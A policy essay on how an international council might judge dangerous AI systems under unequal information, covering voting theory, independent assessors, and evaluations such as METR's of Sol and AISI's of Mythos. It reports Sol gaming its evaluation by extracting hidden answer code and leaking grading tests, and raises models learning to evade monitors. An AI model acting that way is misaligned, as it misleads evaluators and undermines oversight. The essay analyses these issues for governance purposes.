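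Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it submitted work containing code that revealed information about METR's hidden grading tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

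| How METR counted detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The 11.3-hour figure puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, as Transformer notes. The 270-hour figure means it could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. If a council had set its danger threshold at 40 hours, the first figure would have put Sol below it and the second above it, though both come from the same runs.

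The right rule depends on what the council wants to know. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do software work as instructed. If the council is worried about break-ins, a model that finds hidden answers has shown a relevant skill, though not the one the task was meant to measure. Leaving out the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so that rule is less neutral than it sounds.

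METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That may well be right, but METR's own measurement had failed, so it based the conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which came from Sol's developer, OpenAI.

OpenAI also gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol, access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own agent software, all of which can help testers draw out what a model can do. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats. OpenAI set the danger thresholds itself. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol as "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but below "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning a model's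 ability to speed up the development of further models.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR understood the review as a check for trade secrets and says the review did not change its conclusions. It still warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI approved an unflattering report, which is some evidence that it would not suppress the next one. But if METR published nothing about a later model, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had blocked a report or METR had never tested the model.

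METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. A developer that keeps retraining a model until the monitors find nothing may end up with a safe model or with one whose faults the monitors miss. As with the five test runs, the council would need to know how many attempts came before the clean result.

### Four remedies

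Registering tests in advance would expose a developer that showed the council only the one pass out of five attempts. Medical researchers already have to register a clinical trial publicly before enrolling patients if they want a major journal to consider it. A developer could likewise register its tasks, the number of runs and the scoring rule, so the council would know how many results to expect.

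But registration leaves the design to the developer. Kamenica and Gentzkow give trial registration as an example of a setting where their model fits. A could register the test that two thirds of dangerous systems pass, run it as promised and still get its 80 approvals. Reporting only the registered analysis can also leave out unexpected results. If METR had registered its usual scoring rule and reported only that analysis, the public would have seen 11.3 hours and neither of the other figures. Developers should therefore be free to add analyses if they label them as additions.

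Letting the council choose the tests deals with the design problem directly, and its tests don't have to be very good. The test that passes three in ten dangerous systems and fails one in ten safe ones leads to 22 mistakes per hundred systems, compared with 40 for the test A would design. Members who have never run the system may not know what to look for, and developers can train a model to pass tests they know about. If the tests are secret, people outside the council can't easily check that they are fair. These problems are serious, but the council's test would have to make nearly twice as many mistakes to be as bad as A's.

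Requiring A to report all results would reveal the 14 known dangers in the 20% example, but it would also give A a reason to stop testing. Because that council allows the system by default, a test whose result A must report can only reduce A's chance of approval. If A stops testing, the council allows all 20 dangerous systems, and even A doesn't know which they are. Similarly, the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires American prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, but they still largely decide what to investigate. A duty to report therefore needs a duty to test alongside it. Even then, a large developer could hide one bad result among thousands of harmless ones, and a council with few staff might read only the summary.

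Finally, the council could count silence against the member and refuse to approve any system without evidence. In the 20% example, this rule would block all 20 dangerous systems among the silent cases, but also 24 safe ones. If blocking a safe system is as bad as allowing a dangerous one, that is slightly worse than allowing all 44. The rule becomes worthwhile if it makes A test more thoroughly. If A's tests were conclusive 95% of the time, the rule would block only 4 safe systems.

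The rule would still punish members who have no danger to hide and small developers that cannot afford the tests. Iraq, for example, obstructed weapons inspectors before 2003 even though it was later found to have had no stockpiles of banned weapons. The rule also works only if the council is willing to suspend a powerful member's system when that member refuses to explain itself, which the council could hardly do if that member held a veto.

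## How voting and discussion handle unequal knowledge

The council has to decide even if the informed member has shown the others very little. It can vote without discussion, discuss the evidence before voting, or leave the decision to the member who knows most. Which works best depends on how independent the members' judgements are and how far the informed member shares the others' aims.

### Five votes and one briefing

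In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed why a majority vote can be right more often than the individual voters. Suppose five members each judge whether a system is dangerous, and each is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right 84% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least three members make the same mistake.

If all five members rely on one briefing from the host state, they are right or wrong together, so the majority is still right 70% of the time. If two rely on the briefing and the other three run their own tests, the majority is right 78% of the time. If three rely on the briefing, the figure falls back to 70%, because those three always outvote the other two.

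A unanimous vote can be strong or weak evidence. Suppose the chance of danger starts at 60% and all five members call the system safe. The chance falls to about 2% if they judged independently, but only to 39% if they all repeated one briefing. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that judges under someone else's control look much like honest judges who all agree, so a court may do best to acquit when every judge votes to convict, as the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, did. A council on AI need not go that far, but it could ask each member before the vote what their judgement is based on.

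Condorcet's result also assumes that the members are about equally good judges. If A is right 95% of the time and the other four 60% of the time, a majority of the five is right only 80% of the time. The council would do better if the other four abstained, provided A votes honestly.

### When it is better to abstain

*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) shows that an uninformed voter can have good reason to abstain even if voting is no burden and she has a strong opinion. In its example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that is better only if its cost is low. At least one voter knows the cost. The rest believe there is a 90% chance that it is high, so they strongly favor the status quo.

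If all the uninformed voters vote for the status quo, one of them can change the result only when somebody else has voted for the alternative. Informed voters choose the alternative only when the cost is low, so an uninformed voter's vote for the status quo matters only when it is a mistake. If the uninformed voters all switch to the alternative, they might outvote the informed ones when the cost is high. If they all abstain, the informed voters decide.

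Abstaining works in the example because everyone wants the same thing. In the council of five, A wants to allow the system whatever A has found, so if the other four abstain, A allows all the dangerous systems. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's full model includes such voters, called partisans. An uninformed voter may then do better by voting against the side with more partisans. Suppose A always votes to allow, B has tested the system and shares the council's aims, and C, D and E know nothing about it. If C votes to suspend while D and E abstain, C cancels A's vote and B's vote decides.

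*The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) tested these predictions by varying how much voters knew, how many partisans there were and what everyone believed at the start. It found that voters behaved as if they understood the problem, though they adjusted their votes less than the theory predicts. Turnout, winning margins and the quality of the decisions all came close to the predictions.

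Even a voter with some evidence may do best to abstain. *Aggregating Information by Voting* studies a model in which every voter has at least a little expertise, and finds that many of the less expert voters still abstain. On a council, an ally that tested an AI system for a week might likewise defer to one that tested it for three months.

The argument fails when voters want opposite things from the same facts. Kim and Fey (2005) show that the candidate the minority prefers can then be almost sure to win, leaving up to two thirds of the voters dissatisfied. Two rival states might be in this position if evidence that a system is powerful made one want to restrict it and the other want to use it.

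The council's rules also have to make abstention neutral, so that a member who abstains leaves the decision to those who know more. A UN Security Council resolution needs nine votes in favour, so a member that abstains there makes the resolution harder to pass.

### Unanimity and vetoes

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that requiring a unanimous verdict can make a jury more likely both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty. Requiring everyone to agree before the council acts may therefore not protect it from acting by mistake.

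Suppose five council members have each run their own test, which is right 70% of the time. Before the tests, the chance of danger is 50%, and suspending a safe system is as bad as leaving a dangerous one running. The council can suspend the system only if all five agree. Member B's test found no danger, but B's vote affects the outcome only if the other four all vote to suspend. If those four are voting on what their tests found, four of the five tests found danger, so B should also vote to suspend.

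If everyone always reasoned this way, B would learn nothing about the other tests from a vote to suspend. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by voting differently, members whose tests found no danger still vote to suspend 58% of the time.

| Rule | Chance of suspending a safe system | Chance of allowing a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 16% | 16% |
| Unanimity to suspend, members follow their own tests | 0.2% | 83% |
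| Unanimity to suspend, members vote strategically | 18% | 49% |

With strategic voting, unanimity does worse than a majority in both columns.

People do vote this way, at least in part. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people faced a problem like a jury's. Some groups decided by majority and others by unanimity, and some could talk before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own evidence pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual votes well but the groups' verdicts less well, so the table is more useful for understanding the reasoning than for estimating how often a real council would err.

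Discussion can remove the problem. If the five members share their results honestly, they all see the same count and, because they have the same aims, want the same decision. Unanimity then has the same 16% error rate as majority rule. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that, under some conditions, jurors vote sincerely if they can communicate or if disagreement leads to a mistrial, and unanimity then beats every other rule. But a voting rule can affect how much people say. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), Feddersen said that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

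A veto for the informed member can end the discussion. If the council of five needs A's consent to suspend a system, A will block the suspension of all 60 dangerous systems in every hundred and has no reason to explain itself. If the council needs A's consent to allow a system, the veto is harmless because A would never use it. The effect of a veto therefore depends on what happens when the council fails to agree. A system already running usually keeps running, so a host state that can block action has the more powerful kind of veto. It may have that power even without a formal veto, if only its laws can compel the developer to switch the system off.

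If each outsider could veto permission, A would need evidence good enough to convince the most cautious of them. This would give A a reason to run better tests, but it would also let a competitor block a safe system for commercial reasons.

### Facts that nobody puts together

Voting can also fail when no member knows more than the rest. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each votes "guilty" because they know more incriminating facts than exonerating ones, though together the three know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the members can find the best answer only by combining what they know.

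AI incidents can produce hidden profiles. After the attack on Hugging Face, Hugging Face, OpenAI and any third country with a similar breach held different parts of the evidence. Each might reasonably conclude from its own part that the fault was minor, although the parts together could show a serious one.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Each candidate had 16 attributes. Candidate A had eight good and four bad ones, B and C each had four good and four bad, and the rest were neutral. In some groups, every member saw the full list. In others, each member saw all four of A's bad attributes but only two of the eight good ones, and those two differed from member to member. In one version, they also saw all of B's good attributes and only one of the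 four bad ones.

Of the 18 groups in which everyone had the full list, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with split information. This happened even though the experimenters had warned everyone that their lists might be incomplete. Discussion made matters worse in the version that favoured B, where individual support for B rose from 61% beforehand to 75% afterwards. All seven groups with split information that chose A had started with at least two members who preferred it.

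In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, report that groups in the meta-analysis that mentioned more of their members' unique facts tended to make better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56 (1 would be a perfect match). They also report that the share of discussion spent on unique facts had a weaker correlation with decision quality, at 0.25.

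The difference between the two correlations suggests that a council should worry less about repetition than about facts that nobody mentions. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, also found that decision quality depended only on how much unshared information a group discussed. But Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would fail even after sharing every fact, because people give more weight to facts that support their first preference.

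### What helped

A council may benefit most from exchanging facts before positions. In an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups found the best candidate when they discussed the candidates' attributes first, compared with 7% when they began with their preferences. In a related experiment, individuals found the best candidate 61% of the time when they didn't know the others' preferences, compared with 28% when they did. The difference held even if one of the others preferred the best candidate.

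Groups also did better when members knew who had which expertise, when they had to rank all the options, and when someone really disagreed. In a hiring task, Nicholson and colleagues asked groups to imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong and to explain why. This helped the groups share information better and make better decisions.

Assigning people to argue for each option has a weaker record. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave a hidden profile to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, in groups of three. Only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision found the best candidate. Half of these groups had either assigned an advocate to each candidate or filled in a table of strengths and weaknesses. Three of those 21 groups succeeded, compared with five of the 21 that used no procedure. The samples are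 too small to show that the procedures did harm, but they didn't solve the problem. The board members were fairly confident of their decisions, and those who had used a procedure were more convinced that they had weighed the arguments properly.

Leaving the discussion to AI systems would not avoid the problem either. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks on which groups of language models fail in many of the same ways.

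### From student groups to delegations

Experienced decision-makers did about as badly as students, but participants usually had to rely on memory because the experimenters took away the information sheets before the discussion. Government delegates have documents, advisers and weeks to prepare, so they should be less likely to leave out a fact because someone forgot it.

Delegates also have reasons to withhold facts. Toma and Butera (2009), in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, gave 30 groups of three French students a road accident to investigate. Each member had three vital clues that the others lacked, and knew which ones these were. The experimenters told half of the groups to cooperate and half to compete. In the competitive groups, members withheld more of their own clues, were less willing to question their first suspicions and solved the case less often. This reluctance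 to reconsider explained the worse decisions better than the withheld clues did.

This is worrying for a council whose members arrive with instructions. If a government has told its delegate to vote against a suspension, new facts in the meeting may change the delegate's mind but not the vote. Governments could instead give conditional instructions, such as "suspend if two other members have seen the same fault". The chair could ask members to submit their findings before anyone announces a position, then allow a day for delegates to consult their governments. These ideas are untested in diplomacy, but they follow the method that raised success from 7% to 40%.

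The experiments are a poor model of a council where A holds nearly all the relevant facts. In such a council, everyone knows that A has the missing knowledge, and better discussion among B, C, D and E would add little. The laboratory tasks also have a best answer that everyone would accept once they saw all the facts, whereas governments may still disagree about how much risk to take.

### Letting the host decide

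If A holds most of the facts and wants nearly the same outcome as the others, they may do best to let A decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), by the economist Wouter Dessein, compares this kind of delegation with asking for advice. It builds on Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. In that model, if a danger's severity is measured from 0 to 1 and a host wants a response 0.1 weaker than the council does, the host can credibly say only whether the severity is above or below 0.7.

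The usual measure of a bad response in this model is the squared error, which makes a miss twice as large count four times as much. A host that decides for itself always responds 0.1 too weakly, so its squared error is 0.1², or 0.01. If it only advises, the council learns which of two ranges the severity lies in and responds with the midpoint. For a severity spread evenly over a range of width *w*, the expected squared error is *w*²/12. The two ranges have widths 0.7 and 0.3, so the average is

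0.7 × 0.7²/12 + 0.3 × 0.3²/12 ≈ 0.031.

If the council ignores the host and always responds with 0.5, the error is 1/12, or 0.083. Letting the host decide is therefore the best of the three options. The council accepts a small, steady bias but benefits from everything the host knows, whereas vague advice loses most of the detail.

For a bias *b*, the host's own decision has a squared error of *b*². As long as the host can credibly distinguish two ranges, its advice leads to an error of *b*² + 1/48, so advice is always worse by about 0.02. At a bias of 0.25, the advice becomes useless. Delegation still beats ignoring the host until *b*² reaches 1/12, at a bias of about 0.29. (These figures let the host choose a response below 0 when the danger is slight. If it has to stop at 0, the limit rises to about 0.33.)

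Most importantly, the model leaves out that a real council does not know the host's bias. Suppose the council believes the host wants a response 0.1 weaker, but the host may want no response at all. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Squared error if the bias is 0.1 | Squared error if the host wants no response |
|---|---|---|
| The host decides | 0.010 | 0.333 |
| The host decides, but must respond with at least 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.123 |
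| The host advises, and the council believes it | 0.031 | 0.106 |
| The council proposes 0.66, and the host can veto it | 0.044 | 0.333 |
| The council ignores the host and responds with 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

If there is more than about a 23% chance that the host wants no response, the council does better to ignore the host than to let it decide freely. Requiring a minimum response of 0.3 raises that threshold to about 63% and does little harm if the host is well-meaning. In practice, the minimum might be a rule that lets the host choose how to repair a fault but requires it to keep the system off power grids and hospital networks until the repair is done.

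The veto row shows that a council can do better when an informed member has a veto than when the council imposes a response without knowing the severity. A host with a bias of 0.1 blocks the proposal only if the severity is below 0.43, so its veto gives the council information about the severity. But a host that wants no response blocks every proposal, and the council can't tell from one veto which kind of host it is dealing with.

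The model also treats an overreaction and an underreaction of the same size as equally bad, but the underreaction is worse if it could lead to a pandemic. The model assumes that the host knows the true severity, though Powell's speech on Iraq showed how wrong an informed government can be. It also covers only a single decision. If the host keeps deciding, it may gradually become the only member with staff who understand the system, which makes it harder for the others to take back the power to decide.

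### When any member can act alone

Members who can act without a council's permission can also pose a danger. Suppose five laboratories have built the same kind of system, and each could publish its weights, after which anyone could copy it. If the system is dangerous, each laboratory has a 30% chance of wrongly judging it safe, independently of the others. The chance that a majority makes that mistake is 16%. But if each laboratory is free to publish on its own judgment, the chance that at least one does so is 83%.

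Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 article. All five laboratories may mean well, but the most optimistic one decides for everyone. The mistake resembles the winner's curse, which Feddersen and Pesendorfer explain with an auction for an oil lease. If every company bids what it thinks the oil is worth, the winner has probably overestimated its value, because the others all thought it was worth less.

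Before a laboratory acts alone, it should ask why none of the others has acted. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that each member defer to the group, for example by doing what a majority would choose. This can go wrong if one member really does know more. A laboratory that has run the decisive test learns little from the caution of four that haven't, and it might be right to act alone. But an overconfident laboratory would also claim to know more, so a laboratory that makes this claim should show the others its evidence before it acts.

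The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. If any of five members can block a useful repair to shared software, and each independently has a 30% chance of wrongly thinking the repair harmful, at least one will block it 83% of the time. So a council needs to be careful about which actions one member can take alone. A member that temporarily disconnects its own hospitals from a suspect model does limited damage if it is wrong, whereas a laboratory that publishes the model's weights can't get them back.

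### Decisions that expire

When a council has to act before it knows enough, it can choose a measure it can reverse. If the council of five permanently suspends every system, it wrongly suspends 40 safe ones out of every hundred systems. Suppose it instead suspends each system for a month, runs the independent test that passes nine in ten safe systems and three in ten dangerous ones, and follows the result. It then makes 22 lasting mistakes, permanently suspending 4 safe systems and allowing 18 dangerous ones. It also delays the 36 safe systems that pass by a month. The temporary suspension is better as long as each delay does less than half the harm of permanently suspending a safe system.

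The council could also allow the system during that month, but then the 42 dangerous systems that will fail the test would be in use until they fail it. If a month is long enough for the full harm to occur, temporary suspension is always better. Temporary permission makes more sense if any damage would be slow and visible, or if hospitals already depend on the system.

A temporary measure helps only if someone uses the time to learn more. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health lets countries take provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but requires them to seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. When a council suspends an AI system, it could go further and list the tests it wants, who will run them and which results would end the suspension.

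A sunset clause ends a measure on a fixed date unless the council renews it. This protects a developer from a suspension that continues only because nobody has acted to lift it. But if the developer can veto the renewal, it can refuse to cooperate and wait for the suspension to expire. If the suspension instead lasts until the council lifts it, the developer has to produce evidence that its system is safe, but a competitor with a veto can keep a safe system off the market indefinitely.

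The Security Council dealt with a similar problem in 2015, when it endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party to the agreement complained of serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. This stopped Iran's friends on the Council from blocking the sanctions, but it also gave a single accuser great power, whether or not the accusation was sound.

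For AI, a council could let a simple majority impose a two-week suspension but require a larger majority to extend it. If A had not supplied the listed evidence within the two weeks, however, the suspension would continue without a new vote until A did. This would prevent A from ending the suspension by waiting, and competitors from prolonging it once A's results met the published conditions.

The council should also keep a record for later review. Before the vote, each member could write down its estimate of the danger, its evidence and the source of that evidence, and seal the note until the review. Members could then see whether five votes had rested on one briefing, and whether anyone had held a fact that never came up in the discussion.

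## Assessors who do not depend on the informed member's word

If all five votes on a council rest on one briefing, the council needs a second source, such as an independent assessor that examines the system for the council and does not belong to the developer. In the council of five, A's own assurance leaves the odds of danger unchanged, but a pass on the independent test cuts them to a third. An assessor can also make A's statements more informative, because a member that expects someone to check its claims has more to lose by making a false one.

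An assessor needs access to the system, including the version the developer uses internally. It also needs specialists, computing power and time, because a tester without them will find nothing wrong even with a dangerous system. It must be free to publish its findings. And it needs a mandate that the informed member can't withdraw, because an assessor that works by invitation may soften its report on one model for fear of losing access to the next.

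The freedom to publish matters because, without it, the council may be unable to tell a system that failed from one that was never tested. Suppose a council starts with a 20% chance of danger, and the assessor has time to test only half of all systems. It uses the test that nine in ten safe systems and three in ten dangerous ones pass. If A can block bad reports, and the council can't tell which systems were tested, it hears nothing about 61 of every 100 systems, of which 50 were untested and 11 failed. Only 17 of the 61 are dangerous, or 28%, so the council allows them all, including 7 dangerous systems that failed the test. If the assessor could publish, each failure would raise that system's chance of danger to 64%, and the council would suspend all 11.

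### North Korea, 1992–93

In North Korea, the IAEA probably came closer to meeting all four needs than any AI assessor has. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but the agreement that let inspectors in took effect only in April 1992. In May, North Korea declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste left over from making it. Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, told the Security Council in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993) that the two did not match. The mismatch indicated that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. The analyses also suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. Inspectors could not tell from the analyses whether the missing amount was grams, which would be of little military use,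 or kilograms, which might be enough for a bomb.

The agency also had satellite pictures from the United States, which Blix called a third party. In September 1992 two of his officials had visited a building at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre and seen a single storey with military equipment in it. Pictures taken while the building was under construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed a second site, laid out like a nuclear waste store, being covered with earth, trees and shrubs. Looking for waste made sense because it is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

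The samples and the pictures each made up for a weakness in the other. The samples showed that something was missing, but inspectors needed the pictures to know where to look, and the pictures couldn't show what was underground. Mistakes in declarations are common, as Blix acknowledged, so the samples alone might have reflected bad bookkeeping, and the pictures came from a government hostile to North Korea. If each piece of evidence was four times as likely from a state hiding plutonium as from one that had made honest mistakes, the two together were sixteen times as likely, provided they were independent. The agency's visits could also clear a suspect site, as when its officials concluded that another place they saw that September had nothing to do with nuclear work and dropped it.

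North Korea objected to the use of a third party's information. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency answered that its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the two sites. The agency could hardly have given that answer if the American pictures had been its only evidence.

After months of informal requests, Blix formally demanded a special inspection on 9 February 1993. The agreement allowed one when a state's information was inadequate, but the agency had never used this power at an undeclared site. North Korea refused, saying both sites were military. The agency's Board of Governors examined the pictures and the sample results in a closed session and backed the demand without a vote. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board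 found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council.

North Korea could keep inspectors out of the two sites, but it could not stop the agency from reporting the refusal. It also could not cancel the agency's mandate at once, because the agreement stayed in force for three months after a state gave notice of leaving the treaty.

None of this made North Korea comply. In May the Security Council called on it to comply but imposed no penalty, and China still abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but did not open the sites. A 1994 deal with the United States kept inspectors in the country to monitor a freeze of its programme. Almost a decade after the referral, the IAEA still could not verify the 1992 declaration. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

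The agency had given the Council good reason to disbelieve the declaration, but only the Council's members could impose consequences for refusal, and they did not agree to do so. A council that appoints an assessor for AI should therefore decide in advance what happens if a member refuses access. For example, a refusal might automatically extend a suspension.

### AISI's tests of Mythos

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had both access and skill when it tested Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which is capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

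The harder test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6. Mythos did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems.

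AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test may also have understated the model's ability, because Mythos was still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. A bank supervisor could do more with these findings than with Anthropic's claim that the model beat all but the most skilled humans, because AISI distinguished the kinds of network at risk.

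The AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. Luck is a somewhat less likely explanation for the Cooling Tower result, since no model had completed it before. An assessor that tests a model only once may soon be describing a version the developer has replaced.

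The US centre, then called CAISI, also ranked Mythos first. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites a test of how well models write working attacks. Mythos Preview achieved 57.2% of the goals, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

Mosk had no access to the model. He used the public register of software flaws to see what happened at the large American firms that received it early. They more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and took no longer to repair them. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not rise. The doubling doesn't measure the model's ability alone, because Anthropic chose these firms and gave its partners free use of the model. The firms may also have put more staff on the search. The evidence is still useful because the register is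 public, so other researchers can repeat the count without access to the model.

### Whether smaller models could find the same bugs

Some security experts doubted that Mythos was as new as Anthropic implied. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play" but also thought the people panicking about its implications were right.

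Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, tested the doubt in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave eight smaller models the faulty piece of code behind one of Anthropic's main examples, a 17-year-old bug in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight spotted the bug, including a model that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully worked out the subtler 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD.

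Fort had made the task much easier for the models by finding the relevant code for them. A reader pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired version. Fort reran the test with six models, three times on each version. All six found the flaw every time in the faulty code, but three of them also reported one every time in the repaired code. A report from any of those three therefore doesn't change the odds that this code has a flaw. Only one model was right in every run. Fort has a commercial interest in arguing that systems for finding flaws matter more than the models inside them, because AISLE runs its own such system.

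David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, made the models do more of the search. They gave three models the whole file, often thousands of lines long, for each of six bugs linked to Mythos. Each model had three attempts per bug. The models found the right bug in six of the 54 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded five times, a Claude model once and the Chinese model Kimi K2 never. Kimi K2 had spotted the FreeBSD bug in Fort's test, so finding the right code seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

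This experiment has limits too. The models had at most 15 minutes for each stage, and David and Gervais did not run Mythos under the same conditions, so nobody can tell how much better it would have done. David and Gervais also call the Claude model Opus 4.7 but list the identifier of Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, so the model's single success may show little about Opus 4.7.

In *System Over Model*, Fort later removed the help and had cheap models scan the entire core of both FreeBSD and OpenBSD. Fort reports that they found real bugs. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar puts the cost of finding the FreeBSD bug this way at under $100. When clearbluejar tried this with two freely downloadable models, both at first appeared to miss the bug.

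Restricting Mythos therefore probably does less to keep attackers from finding flaws than Anthropic's announcement suggested. The case for restriction is stronger for complete attacks. Fort's models could explain how someone might exploit the FreeBSD bug, but none came up with Mythos's method of delivering the attack in 15 separate pieces. Several suggested other methods, which Fort did not test. Neither his experiments nor David and Gervais's bear on AISI's finding that Mythos could sometimes take over a simulated network from start to finish.

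### Public assessors and their mandates

AISI's weakness is that no law requires developers to give it their models. When the White House asked in September to test new models first, AISI had no legal way to insist.

The American centre, renamed CAISSI in the autumn, should find access easier because it is in the host state. In 2025 OpenAI gave both institutes early versions of its o3 model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). But the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent director. It hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

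Some people told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. That may be true, and it could make the centre more useful to Washington. But an assessor that tests a model and shares the results only with the White House adds to the host state's private information without informing other governments.

CAISI is also small. The AP puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. Published figures for CAISI can differ because the $10 million covers only the centre itself, while broader counts may include AI staff and money elsewhere in its parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On the narrower count, the United States, which has most of the leading developers, spends far less on its public assessor than Britain does.

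The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the classified American process for measuring cyber capabilities because the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money. These assessors would help the US government check its own judgement. They would help allies less, because they would be independent of the companies but not of the US government.

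The EU's AI Office has the mandate that the other assessors lack. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

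These powers resemble the IAEA's special inspections, but they carry a penalty, and a developer cannot cancel them by ending a partnership. However, they apply only to models on the EU market. A company could keep its most dangerous model out of Europe, and lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers a model that a developer uses only internally. The AI Office also needs more people who know how to test the models it obtains by law. In the spring it had to analyse Mythos without running it.

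AI security institutes in other countries could share that skill. Ten members, including Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the United States, launched an international network in November 2024. In their first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same exercises on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. Joint tests can show whether two institutes get different results because of the model or because of how they test it. A council would need to know this before comparing their reports. The tests do not give Kenya or Japan access to a model that a developer has kept private, and the network has no power to demand it.

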